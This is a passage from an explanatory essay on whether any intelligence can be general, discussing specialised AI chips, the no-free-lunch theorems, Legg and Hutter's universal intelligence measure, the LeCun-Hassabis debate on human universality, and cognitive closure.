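By these figures, the HC1 is 48 times as fast as the GPU and produces 192 times as many tokens per joule. The energy comparison is probably unfair to the GPU, because it divides one user's tokens by the power of the whole chip, and a GPU normally serves many users at once. The Cerebras chip, which takes up an entire silicon wafer, is nearly six times as fast as the GPU but produces fewer tokens per joule, so specialising doesn't guarantee an advantage on every measure.

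*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models (2026)* reviews many such chips and finds that specialisation brings large gains on the operation a chip targets but smaller gains on the whole job. It also reports that a Groq system serves each user about ten times as fast as Nvidia's H100 GPU on a larger model. The Groq system uses 576 chips in about nine racks, so much of that speed presumably comes from the amount of hardware.

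*From LLM to Silicon* also proposes a more specialised chip that stores the model in permanent memory. Reading a bit from permanent memory takes about 0.5 picojoules, against about 20 from ordinary memory. The chip's estimated speed is 29,809 tokens a second at 51 watts, but this comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has built the chip yet. The design saves energy but makes the chip less flexible. Nobody can rewrite permanent memory, so an owner who wanted to run a better model would have to buy another chip.

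Giving up flexibility is worthwhile only if there is enough of one kind of work. Google discussed special chips as early as 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that could use them could run on its spare computers at almost no cost. It reversed that decision in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would require its data centres to double in size.

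Google also kept its CPUs. Each TPU plugs into an ordinary server, whose CPUs send it instructions. The server that Jouppi and colleagues tested had a rated power of 504 watts with two CPUs alone, and 861 watts with four TPUs added. With about 70 per cent more power, it became many times faster at one important job, running neural networks, and was no worse at running any other program. It wasn't the best possible machine for neural networks, since a server that devoted more of its power to TPUs would have been faster still.

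## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove about intelligence?

The trade-offs in yeasts and chips come from limited resources, so more resources can relax them. The no-free-lunch theorems concern a limit that remains even with unlimited resources, because it comes from not knowing which problem one faces. They prove that all learning methods, and all methods of searching for a good solution, perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems weighted equally. Chollet, Hoel, and Goldfeder and colleagues have all used the theorems to argue that no intelligence is general.

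### The two theorems

David Wolpert published the first theorem, about learning, in 1996. He and William Macready published one about search in 1997. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains both.

A search problem consists of a set of candidate solutions and a function $f$ that gives each candidate a value, such as the length of a delivery route. The searcher doesn't know $f$ and can only try candidates one at a time. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next candidate on the basis of the values found so far. Let $\Phi$ be any measure of success that depends only on those values, such as the shortest route found after $m$ tries. Then for any two algorithms $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$,

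$$\sum_{f} \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, \mathcal{A}) = \sum_{f} \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, \mathcal{B})$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected success and the sum runs over every possible function. If $\mathcal{A}$ beats $\mathcal{B}$ on some functions, it must lose on others by the same total amount. Wolpert gives the example of an algorithm that looks for low values by going downhill and a perverse one that goes uphill. Over all functions, the perverse one wins as much as it loses. This sounds absurd because people imagine smooth landscapes. In most of the possible functions, neighbouring candidates have unrelated values, so a slope gives no clue to what lies beyond it.

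The proof compares algorithms by how many different candidates they try, ignoring computing time and repeat visits to the same candidate. *Social Algorithms* (2018) points out that real algorithms may not strictly meet the no-revisiting condition, so one could be somewhat better than another.

In a learning problem, the learner sees some inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and has to label new ones. The theorem covers only errors on the new inputs, since any learner can memorise the ones it has seen. Under some common rules for scoring mistakes, every learner has the same expected error on the new inputs, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them.

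### Three inputs and eight functions

A small case is easy to prove. Suppose there are three inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, which makes $2^3 = 8$ possible functions. A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. Exactly two functions fit any pair of labels it sees, and they differ only in the third label. If it sees 0 and 0, for instance, the function could be 000 or 001. Any guess is right for one of the two, so every learner is right for four of the eight functions.

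One learner predicts that patterns will continue, so it repeats a label it has seen twice and carries on an alternation. A second learner always predicts the opposite of the first.

| Function | Pattern learner | Opposite learner | Equal weights | Constants favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Right | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 001 | Wrong | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 010 | Right | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
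| 011 | Wrong | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 100 | Wrong | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 110 | Wrong | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 111 | Right | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With equal weights, both learners score 1/2. The last column gives the two constant functions, 000 and 111, half the total weight between them. The pattern learner then scores

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac14 = \tfrac23$$

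and the opposite learner scores 1/3. More generally, if the constant functions have a combined weight of $w$ and the other six share the rest equally, the pattern learner scores $(1 + 2w)/3$, which beats chance as soon as $w$ is more than a quarter.

Unequal weights don't always break the tie between learners. If 000 and 001 each have a weight of 1/4 and the other six functions have 1/12 each, every learner again scores 1/2, because the two functions that fit any pair of labels still have equal weight. If 001 and 110 had the extra weight instead, the opposite learner would do better. Wolpert insists that evidence that real-world problems are not all equally likely is not, on its own, evidence for any particular algorithm.

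Both results follow from a simple formula. If $P(f)$ is the weight of function $f$ and $s(\mathcal{A}, f)$ is how well algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ does on it, then

$$\text{average score of } \mathcal{A} = \sum_{f} P(f)\, s(\mathcal{A}, f)$$

The weights describe the world, and an algorithm does well when it scores highly on the functions that carry the most weight. To beat chance, a learner needs assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations over others, which computer scientists call its *inductive bias*.

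### Proteins and laundry

Chollet made the boldest use of the theorems in a 2017 essay against the idea that AIs could rapidly design ever more intelligent AIs. Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group he helped to found. He quotes Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we know this "for a fact" because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

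This argument would also imply that people are no more intelligent than lizards, because both perform at chance when every possible problem counts equally. As a reader of Hoel's essay remarks, people still beat lizards at a huge variety of problems in practice. Chollet's later scale avoids this difficulty by defining degrees of generality according to the range of problems a system can handle.

Hoel does not rely on the theorems directly, because they ignore how likely each problem is. In The Intrinsic Perspective he proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that covers evolution, learning and engineering. Under this principle, adapting a brain or a neural network to do one thing makes it worse at something else. He expects the principle to apply more strongly when the environment is more changeable and when different environments are closer to equally likely.

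The small case supports his point about evenness, since the pattern learner's advantage vanishes as $w$ falls to a quarter. But an environment can change quickly and still be far from even. Weather, prey and rivals change while gravity and arithmetic stay the same, and a learner can exploit whatever stays the same.

Hoel's evidence from AI is that a network trained on one task often does badly at another, and that no simple game-playing program in Julian Togelius's research did well across a range of computer games. Poor results on a second task show only that the training didn't help with it. They would show a handicap only if the trained network did worse than an untrained one. Hoel has since acknowledged that single agents can now do very well at several tasks. His principle may hold in particular cases, but the theorems don't prove it. It needs evidence from organisms and machines, and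 that evidence is mixed on trade-offs.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue that any definition of AGI that covers literally every computable task is unachievable, because no single algorithm is best for every problem. The small case confirms this premise. No learner can get both 000 and 001 right, because the two differ only in the third label, which the learner has to guess, and changing the weights doesn't alter that. They also treat their argument about finite energy as a restatement of the theorem, but it is a separate argument, because a learner with unlimited energy would still have to guess the third label.

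They also use the theorems to argue for specialised AI. Partly because of the theorems, they expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at folding proteins unless it develops specialised parts of its own. They may be right, but the theorems don't imply it. Let 000 stand for proteins and 111 for laundry. The pattern learner gets both right, so no specialist can beat it at either. It gets 001 and 110 wrong, but those may be problems nobody has. The theorems imply that an algorithm must do worse on some problems, but not that these include any particular task we care about.

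### Predicting a coin

MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who responded to Chollet by calling the theorem the trivial statement that nobody can outperform "brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem". He thought it a bad sign that anyone would cite the theorem to show anything useful about the limits of AI.

Yudkowsky spells out the objection with coins that may be biased. His simplest predictor always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. It is perfect for a coin that comes up heads 73 per cent of the time and learns nothing about any other coin. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives

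$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M + 1}{M + N + 2}$$

Before any flips this is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about 67 per cent.

We can compare predictors by giving each a penalty of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for each outcome, where $p$ is the probability it had given that outcome. A prediction of 50 per cent always receives a penalty of one bit. The table shows the total penalties for four sequences of 100 flips.

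| Predictor | 50 heads | 73 heads | 7 heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always 73% heads | 117.2 | 84.1 | 178.9 | 140.1 |
| Laplace's rule | 103.0 | 87.3 | 40.6 | 95.6 |

The fixed guess of 73 per cent beats Laplace's rule only on the coin it was made for, and only by about 3 bits. Laplace's rule does well on any strongly biased coin and loses little on a fair one. It does badly on the repeating sequence because it uses only the counts of heads and tails, not their order. A person would notice the repetition within a few rounds and lose almost nothing after that.

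Yudkowsky therefore ranks people as more general than Laplace's rule, and Solomonoff induction as more general than people. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that no computer can carry out. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far, and gives a program that is $\ell$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Shorter programs get more weight, but none of these programs gets zero, so with enough data the method learns any pattern that a compact program can generate.

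This generality makes predictions worse on sequences that have no pattern. Averaged over every possible sequence of 100 flips, each counted equally, Laplace's rule has a penalty of about 102 bits. Always predicting 50 per cent has a penalty of 100, and no predictor can do better on that average under this scoring. Yudkowsky comments that the lunch may not be free, but it is "not all that expensive". A predictor that weighted every sequence equally would avoid the extra penalty, but it could never learn anything, and would still give tails a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row.

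### Data that compress

Yudkowsky assumes that our universe is full of simple patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A random string has no description much shorter than itself, and nearly all possible strings are like this. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 1,024 can be shortened by 11 bits or more. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over random data.

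Real data are different from random data. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels in various datasets, then used the networks to compress those labels. If a network usually gives the right label a high probability, the labels take very few bits to store. They also counted the size of the network and of the code needed to unpack everything. For image collections and most of the tables of data they tried, the total was still far smaller than a plain list of the labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

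They also tested whether the assumptions built into learning methods for one field suit other fields. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and used these pictures to train a type of network designed for photographs. The design was badly suited to the task because neighbouring pixels were unrelated, but the networks still predicted well. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of the trained networks accounted for nearly all of their success.

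Language models showed the same bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues wrote short arithmetic formulas that generate sequences, such as $(2 + i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula needed to generate it became more complicated. Larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than smaller versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings produced simple strings of 0s and 1s far more often than expected by chance.

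Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose the right method for each problem, though people who cite the theorems often conclude that this takes an expert. They calculate that if one tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picked the best, there would be a 99 per cent probability that its accuracy on new examples was within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. They also combined a small image network that does well with little data and a large one that does well with a lot, and added a mild preference for the small one. The combination worked well with either amount of data.

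These experiments used models that are now old, and the datasets aren't a fair sample of everything in the universe, because researchers mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. But they are a reasonable sample of what people want to predict, which is what matters for a claim about useful AI. Goldblum and colleagues don't claim that their networks are universal either. They note that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation per input and fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure.

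### What still has to be assumed

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about which assumptions to build into a model. Wolpert defends the theorems' importance, but not Chollet's use of them. He regards giving all problems equal weight as a device for proving things about algorithms, and writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating it. He sees the theorems as a reminder that any claim that one algorithm is better than another rests on an assumption about the world.

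Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the held-back part. Wolpert imagines a second researcher who keeps the method that does worst. Averaged equally over all possible functions, the second researcher does as well as the first. No scientist would work that way, and Wolpert agrees that it is hard even to construct cases where the second does better. But nobody has managed to state mathematically what assumption about the world makes the first researcher right.

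He applies the same point to arguments from simplicity. Some theorists claim to have refuted the theorems by giving simple hypotheses more weight, and he replies that they have only assumed a particular set of weights. Measurements like Goldblum's don't remove the assumption, because they describe data that people already have. To conclude that future data will also be simple, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't justify this assumption without arguing in a circle.

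Wolpert is right about the logic, but his point doesn't support a limit specific to AI. People rely on the same assumption whenever they expect bread to nourish them, so if it were false, human intelligence would fail too.

Wolpert also notes that the theorems compare only total performance, which leaves open how two algorithms with equal totals differ across individual problems. One might win by a large margin on a few problems and lose by a little on many, while the other never wins by a large margin. He speculates that comparing these differences might one day justify cross-validation without an assumption about the world.

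### Weighting environments by simplicity

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Hutter, measures intelligence with a formula that makes its assumption about how to weight environments explicit. Like a weighted average, the formula multiplies the reward an agent can expect in each environment, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$, by a weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and adds the results. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Solomonoff induction gives the same weights to programs. An agent can be any rule that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, and the environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so no environment can dominate the sum by offering large rewards.

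Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, but then gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for a definition of intelligence.

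By this measure, Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low. It excels in one fairly complicated environment, which has a tiny weight, and is useless elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, because it gains a little reward in almost every environment.

Hoel says Einstein would score low because there are so many problems people are bad at, but with these weights most problems barely affect the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure because environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments but don't know how they would do in harder ones. They suggest that some learning algorithms might outscore people, because much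 of the human brain is devoted to the senses.

A more serious objection is that $K$, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms on the *reference machine*. Switching machines changes the length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. That amount hardly matters when measuring how far a long file compresses, but length is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

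Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. Imagine an environment with two buttons, where the first press fixes the reward for ever, at the maximum for the left button and at nothing for the right. If the weights give this environment 0.999 of the total, an agent that presses left first will score more than 0.999 and one that presses right first will score less than 0.001, whatever they would do in other environments. Leike and Hutter extended the idea to show that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. Another machine gives the theoretically perfect agent, AIXI, a score close to the minimum.

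They call the machines in their proofs unnatural because these machines have short programs for bizarre environments. A definition of a natural machine would help, but nobody has yet found one. One could require that a simple machine be able to imitate it with a short program, but then one would have to choose the simple machine. So the formula gives a definite ranking only after somebody has chosen the weights, as one would expect from Wolpert's view. In practice the choice is still not arbitrary, because a machine that makes the two-button environment simpler than a falling stone describes our world badly.

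### Losing where it doesn't matter

The theorems imply the weak conclusion that no mind is universal, but simpler examples also show it. No learner gets both 000 and 001 right. No agent does well in both the two-button environment and its mirror image, where the right button is the good one, because it has to press a button before it can learn anything. Leike and Hutter prove a more general result. Given any two agents that behave differently, one can build an environment that leads them to a situation where they choose differently, then rewards one choice forever and the other never. So a superintelligence could not outperform a thermostat in every computable environment, because some environments reward exactly what the thermostat does.

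We can conclude little about real minds from the theorems because they average performance over all possible functions, and the tasks people care about are a negligible fraction of these. Even small problems have an enormous number of possible functions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are $2^{1024}$ ways to label those sets 0 or 1, a number with 309 digits. An AI could do better than people at every task they care about and still have the same average, by doing worse on functions that look like noise.

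The middle conclusion would follow only if success at one task in the human range ruled out success at another, as it does with 000 and 001. The tasks can't conflict like that at the level people have reached, because the same kind of brain learns all of them. The theorems apply to any rule that turns experience into guesses, whether it runs in neurons or in silicon, so they can't rule out a machine that learns the same tasks to that level.

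The theorems don't support the strong conclusion either. People do better than chance at research, persuasion and strategy because their assumptions fit the world to some extent. A machine whose assumptions fitted better, or that learned more from the same evidence, would do better than people. Ruling out such a machine would require showing that human assumptions already fit about as well as any could, and the theorems give no reason to believe that they do.

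## Is the human brain universal, or are some problems closed to it?

No mind can do well at every problem, but a mind might still be universal in the weaker sense that it could eventually work out anything any other mind could. Some physicists and AI researchers believe that people are universal in this sense, citing a result from the theory of computation. Some philosophers disagree and think human nature prevents us from ever answering certain questions.

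### A clerk with unlimited paper

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works like a clerk doing sums by hand. A *Turing machine* has a paper tape divided into squares, each either blank or marked with a symbol, and it reads one square at a time. It is in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next.

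A very simple machine adds one to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand digit and moves left, changing every 1 to a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank square. It changes that to a 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, it turns the last two digits into 0s and the digit before them into a 1, giving 1100, which is twelve.

That machine can do nothing else. But anyone can write its rules as a string of symbols, and Turing showed that a single machine can read any other machine's rules from its own tape and do whatever the other machine would do. Such a machine is called a *universal Turing machine*, and it can be simple. Yurii Rogozhin found one with only 22 rules.

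A person with a pencil, an eraser and unlimited paper can do the same work. At each step they read one symbol, find the matching rule, write a symbol and move along. They need to remember almost nothing, because they can note the current state on a scrap of paper. Given unlimited time as well, that person is Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation. A home computer from the 1980s is also Turing-complete if someone keeps supplying it with memory.

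A machine that is universal in this sense still can't solve every problem. Turing also proved that no machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. And the clerk can only carry out a program that somebody has supplied, and can follow a translation program without knowing either language.

### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He thinks universality tends to arrive suddenly. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols for larger and larger numbers, but once the value of a digit depends on its position, ten digits are enough for every whole number. In his view, human minds crossed a similar threshold and the minds of other animals did not.

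He argues that any advantage another intelligence had over us would lie in its hardware or its software. Better hardware would give it only more speed and memory, which people can get from computers. A universal machine can run any program, so people could run the other intelligence's software too.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the part about software. A clerk who simulated an alien mind with pencil and paper would be running a program that understood alien physics, but the clerk wouldn't understand the physics. Deutsch's argument requires people to be able to learn any explanation, which is a different ability from following rules, and Turing's result doesn't cover it. The history of science supports him better, because people with the same brains as hunter-gatherers have explained starlight, inheritance and the structure of atoms. This is good evidence that human understanding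 reaches very far, but it can't show that there is no limit, because a list of things people have explained leaves out anything they can't.

Kelly accepts that all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time, but objects that no real computer has either. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second and searches for a minute before each move. A clerk working through the same program at one position a minute would eventually choose the same move, but only after 114 years, which is too long to play a game.

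Kelly also claims that equivalent thinking requires equivalent material, so a very human-like mind would have to run on human-like tissue. His point about time doesn't establish this, because a machine that imitates another isn't always too slow. For example, an ordinary laptop runs games written for 1980s consoles at full speed, though its chips are very different from theirs.

The example of the clerk shows that people can do whatever computers can, given time. Whether a computer could do whatever a brain can depends on whether the brain's work is computation. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that it is not, and Simon (2024) rejects their argument in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. The world is full of systems that no computer can model accurately, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later, yet people cope with these systems. Landgrebe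 and Smith argue that if brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling such systems accurately, so brains are not computers. But coping rarely requires an accurate model. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level in unpredictable turbulence by measuring each tilt and correcting it.

### What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

LeCun called human generality "simply an illusion" on a podcast in December 2025. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, The Decoder reports. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning about. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

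This defence is odd, because it supports the generality of the brain by appealing to a kind of universality. It is also too weak, because a 1980s home computer is a Turing machine in the same approximate sense, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. A person differs from that computer in being able to learn without somebody else writing the program, and a theorem about running programs can't show how far that ability extends.

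Goldfeder and colleagues reject the appeal to Turing. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and think it would make no difference if they were, because real brains have finite resources.

Hassabis's second argument doesn't rely on infinite resources. LeCun had said that people "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, and the Boeing 747 too. This evidence of what people have done is much more relevant to whether they are general than an argument from infinite resources.

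*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) argues that LeCun can deny that people have general intelligence only by counting every possible problem in every possible universe. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports on researchers who believe AGI has already arrived and who also reject that standard. They don't require a machine to do every cognitive task, because no individual person can.

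Much of the disagreement is about the term "AGI". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum discussion, includes LeCun's prediction that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Commenters there point out that this would meet most people's definition of AGI, and that he could simply say he dislikes the term. But LeCun also has an argument about the brain itself that doesn't depend on terminology.

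### Counting functions

In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he starts from the optic nerve, which carries about a million fibres from each eye. He treats each fibre as a yes-or-no signal and asks how many ways there are to sort the possible patterns of signals into two groups, such as pictures with a cat in them and pictures without. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs there are $2^n$ patterns. Each pattern can go into either group, so the number of different ways to sort them, or functions, is

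$$2^{2^n}$$

| Yes-or-no inputs | Possible patterns | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 49 | 563 trillion | A number with 169 trillion digits |

There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible Boolean functions of a million binary inputs. The transcript gives $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is only the number of input patterns and greatly understates LeCun's case.

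Now suppose that $B$ bits are enough to describe a brain completely, including everything it has learned. There are only $2^B$ different descriptions of that length, so brains of that size can realise at most $2^B$ functions, however anyone trains them. As a share of all the functions of $n$ inputs, this is at most

$$\frac{2^B}{2^{2^n}} = 2^{\,B - 2^n}$$

A device with 10 bits of memory could compute at most 1,024 of the 4.3 billion functions of five inputs, or about one in four million. A brain with $B$ bits of memory cannot compute every function of $n$ inputs if $2^n$ is larger than $B$.

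A human brain reaches this point with only 49 inputs. Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* describes research which found that synapses, the junctions between neurons, come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. The size of one synapse can therefore store $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. A common estimate is that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so their sizes would hold 470 trillion bits. A black-and-white picture seven pixels wide and seven high has 49 pixels, and there are more than 470 trillion possible pictures of that size. No brain of this capacity could learn every possible way to sort them into two groups.

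A better estimate of $B$ would barely change the result. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 more bits per synapse. That would multiply the total by nearly nine, to about 4,100 trillion bits, but the brain would still fall short at 52 inputs. A computer with an exabyte of storage, about 2,000 times as much, would fall short at 63.

The count assumes that $B$ is fixed, but the clerk can always get more paper. For any one of the missing functions, a person could in principle write down the correct answer for each of the 563 trillion pictures and look it up when needed. At one picture a second, writing the list would take nearly 18 million years. So LeCun's count doesn't contradict Hassabis's claim about Turing machines, because only Hassabis lets time and memory grow without limit.

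### Functions nobody would miss

Nearly all of the missing functions are noise, with no description much shorter than the full list of their answers. To specify one, a person would have to write out all 563 trillion answers, which would leave nothing to compute. Problems that people can specify in a sentence or a page are a very different sample of functions.

LeCun said in India in February 2026 that "we think we're general because we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He then listed tasks that people do terribly compared with computers, such as planning routes, playing chess and solving equations. But people posed all these problems and wrote the programs that solve them.

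LeCun gives a better example in the AI Podcast. When physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature, they leave out the position and movement of every molecule, which is almost everything about the gas. They call the energy in that unknown motion heat. He suggests that the motion may contain strong structure that people are not wired to perceive. This is certainly true in one respect. After a gas spreads from one corner to fill a box, the exact motions of its molecules still reflect where it started, and precisely reversing all of them would send the gas back. Nobody can see this structure, but physicists have worked out mathematically that it exists.

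Some functions with a short description and an obvious use are also beyond an unaided brain. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists examples that narrow AI systems had already managed, such as estimating a person's age and whether they smoke from a photograph of the retina, working out passwords from the sound of typing, and using a light bulb as a microphone. People still found these functions, by building machines that could detect the patterns.

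Yampolskiy also cites an example from Chollet. When people see a map of towns, they are fairly good at finding a short route that visits them all. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited town. The two tasks look almost the same, so the difference in performance shows how specialised human intuition is. But a person who knows the rule can follow it with a ruler and do just as well.

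As his own example of a limit on what people can learn, LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that connects the fibres in random order, so that neighbouring points in the world end up far apart in the visual cortex. Cells in the visual cortex mostly connect to cells nearby, so he expects that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Yampolskiy treats this as a task that no human could learn, which is a stronger claim than LeCun's. Nobody has tried the operation, but LeCun is probably right that the child would see less well. However, a computer could learn which fibres tend to be active together, so a device could restore their order even if the brain couldn't do so on its own.

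### Are people above a threshold?

Participants in online debates about AI risk often defend a version of Deutsch's view by comparing people with chimpanzees. Human civilisation has built aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees would never do however long they had. Defenders can't think of anything similarly useful that a superintelligent machine could do but human civilisation couldn't do before the end of the universe. On this view, a machine with an enormous working memory and a million simultaneous trains of thought might solve in a year a problem that would take mathematicians centuries, but people could eventually reach the same results.

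Critics reply that people differ too much for the human brain to be universal. Many people never manage to learn quantum physics, and it would be a strange coincidence if the threshold for universality fell within the range of human ability. Defenders reasonably answer that the first species to cross such a threshold would start building a civilisation soon afterwards, so its members would be only just above it. This explains why people would be near a threshold if one exists, but it isn't evidence that one does, and it doesn't rule out a second, higher threshold.

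The test is also too easy for people to pass. If they may use any computer they can build, every problem that a machine solves counts as one that people solve, so people can never fail. Giving them until the end of the universe ignores the advantage of speed, because a cure that takes people 400 years to find can't help anyone who has the disease now.

Some defenders add that people could at least describe any problem they can't solve, because human language can describe anything. Critics point to Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers, and say that nobody could state Fermat's last theorem in it. This seems to be a limit of the vocabulary and not of the speakers, who can learn other languages. But being able to state a problem doesn't mean being able to solve it, as the unsolved problems in mathematics show.

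Yampolskiy has a simpler reason for denying that humans are universal. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and humans don't qualify because they can't read age from a retina or learn to communicate as dolphins do. He would therefore reserve the term AGI for a mind that can learn everything learnable, and call an AI that can learn only what humans can "human-level". He imagines a company announcing a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explaining that most people can't either.

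He suggests that we can prove a task is beyond people, without having anyone try it, by showing that even 120 years of learning wouldn't be enough. At 10 bits a second, the approximate rate of human behaviour, a person who never slept would take in about 4.7 gigabytes in 120 years. No unaided person could therefore recite a random 5-gigabyte file, although a phone can store one.

Humans fall short of Yampolskiy's definition of general intelligence because it requires universality. What he calls human-level AI is what most people in this debate call AGI, so his conclusion is the weak one in other words. Since his AGI can already learn everything, he equates it with superintelligence, and he says this settles the dispute over how fast AI will move from one to the other in favour of a sudden jump. But a definition can't settle how long engineers would take to get from human-level AI to something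 far better. He is also wrong that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by choosing among many algorithms, because a rule for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorems apply to it too.

### Thoughts people cannot think

Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who noted that dogs smell odours and hear sounds that people can't. Hamming saw no reason to be surprised by the idea that "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think". Philosophers call this *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a problem if, by its nature, it cannot grasp the answer.

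Since the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky has distinguished *problems*, which people have some idea how to tackle, from *mysteries*, which are beyond their abilities. His example is a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every junction whose number is prime, because it can't form the idea of a prime number. Chomsky thinks people must have similar gaps. The inborn structure that lets children learn human languages so fast would also prevent them from learning some other conceivable languages, and he expects the human talent for science to have limits for the same reason.

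This makes some limits likely, but it doesn't show what they are. An inborn preference for some ideas also doesn't necessarily stop us from accepting others. Physicists came to accept quantum theory, even though it seemed unnatural, because the evidence was good enough.

Fodor agreed with Chomsky that human thought has limits, and argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that these limits don't depend on modules. Even a general-purpose learner starts with a set of basic concepts and ways of combining them, and there may be thoughts that no combination produces. If he is right, evidence that the brain is a general-purpose learner doesn't show that it can learn everything.

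Colin McGinn went further and named consciousness as a specific mystery. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness but that people can't grasp what it is. Introspection shows people their experiences but nothing about the brain. Observing the brain reveals only things in space, such as cells and electric currents, and any theory built to explain those observations will describe only more things of the same sort. Neither method leads to the property that connects the brain to experience.

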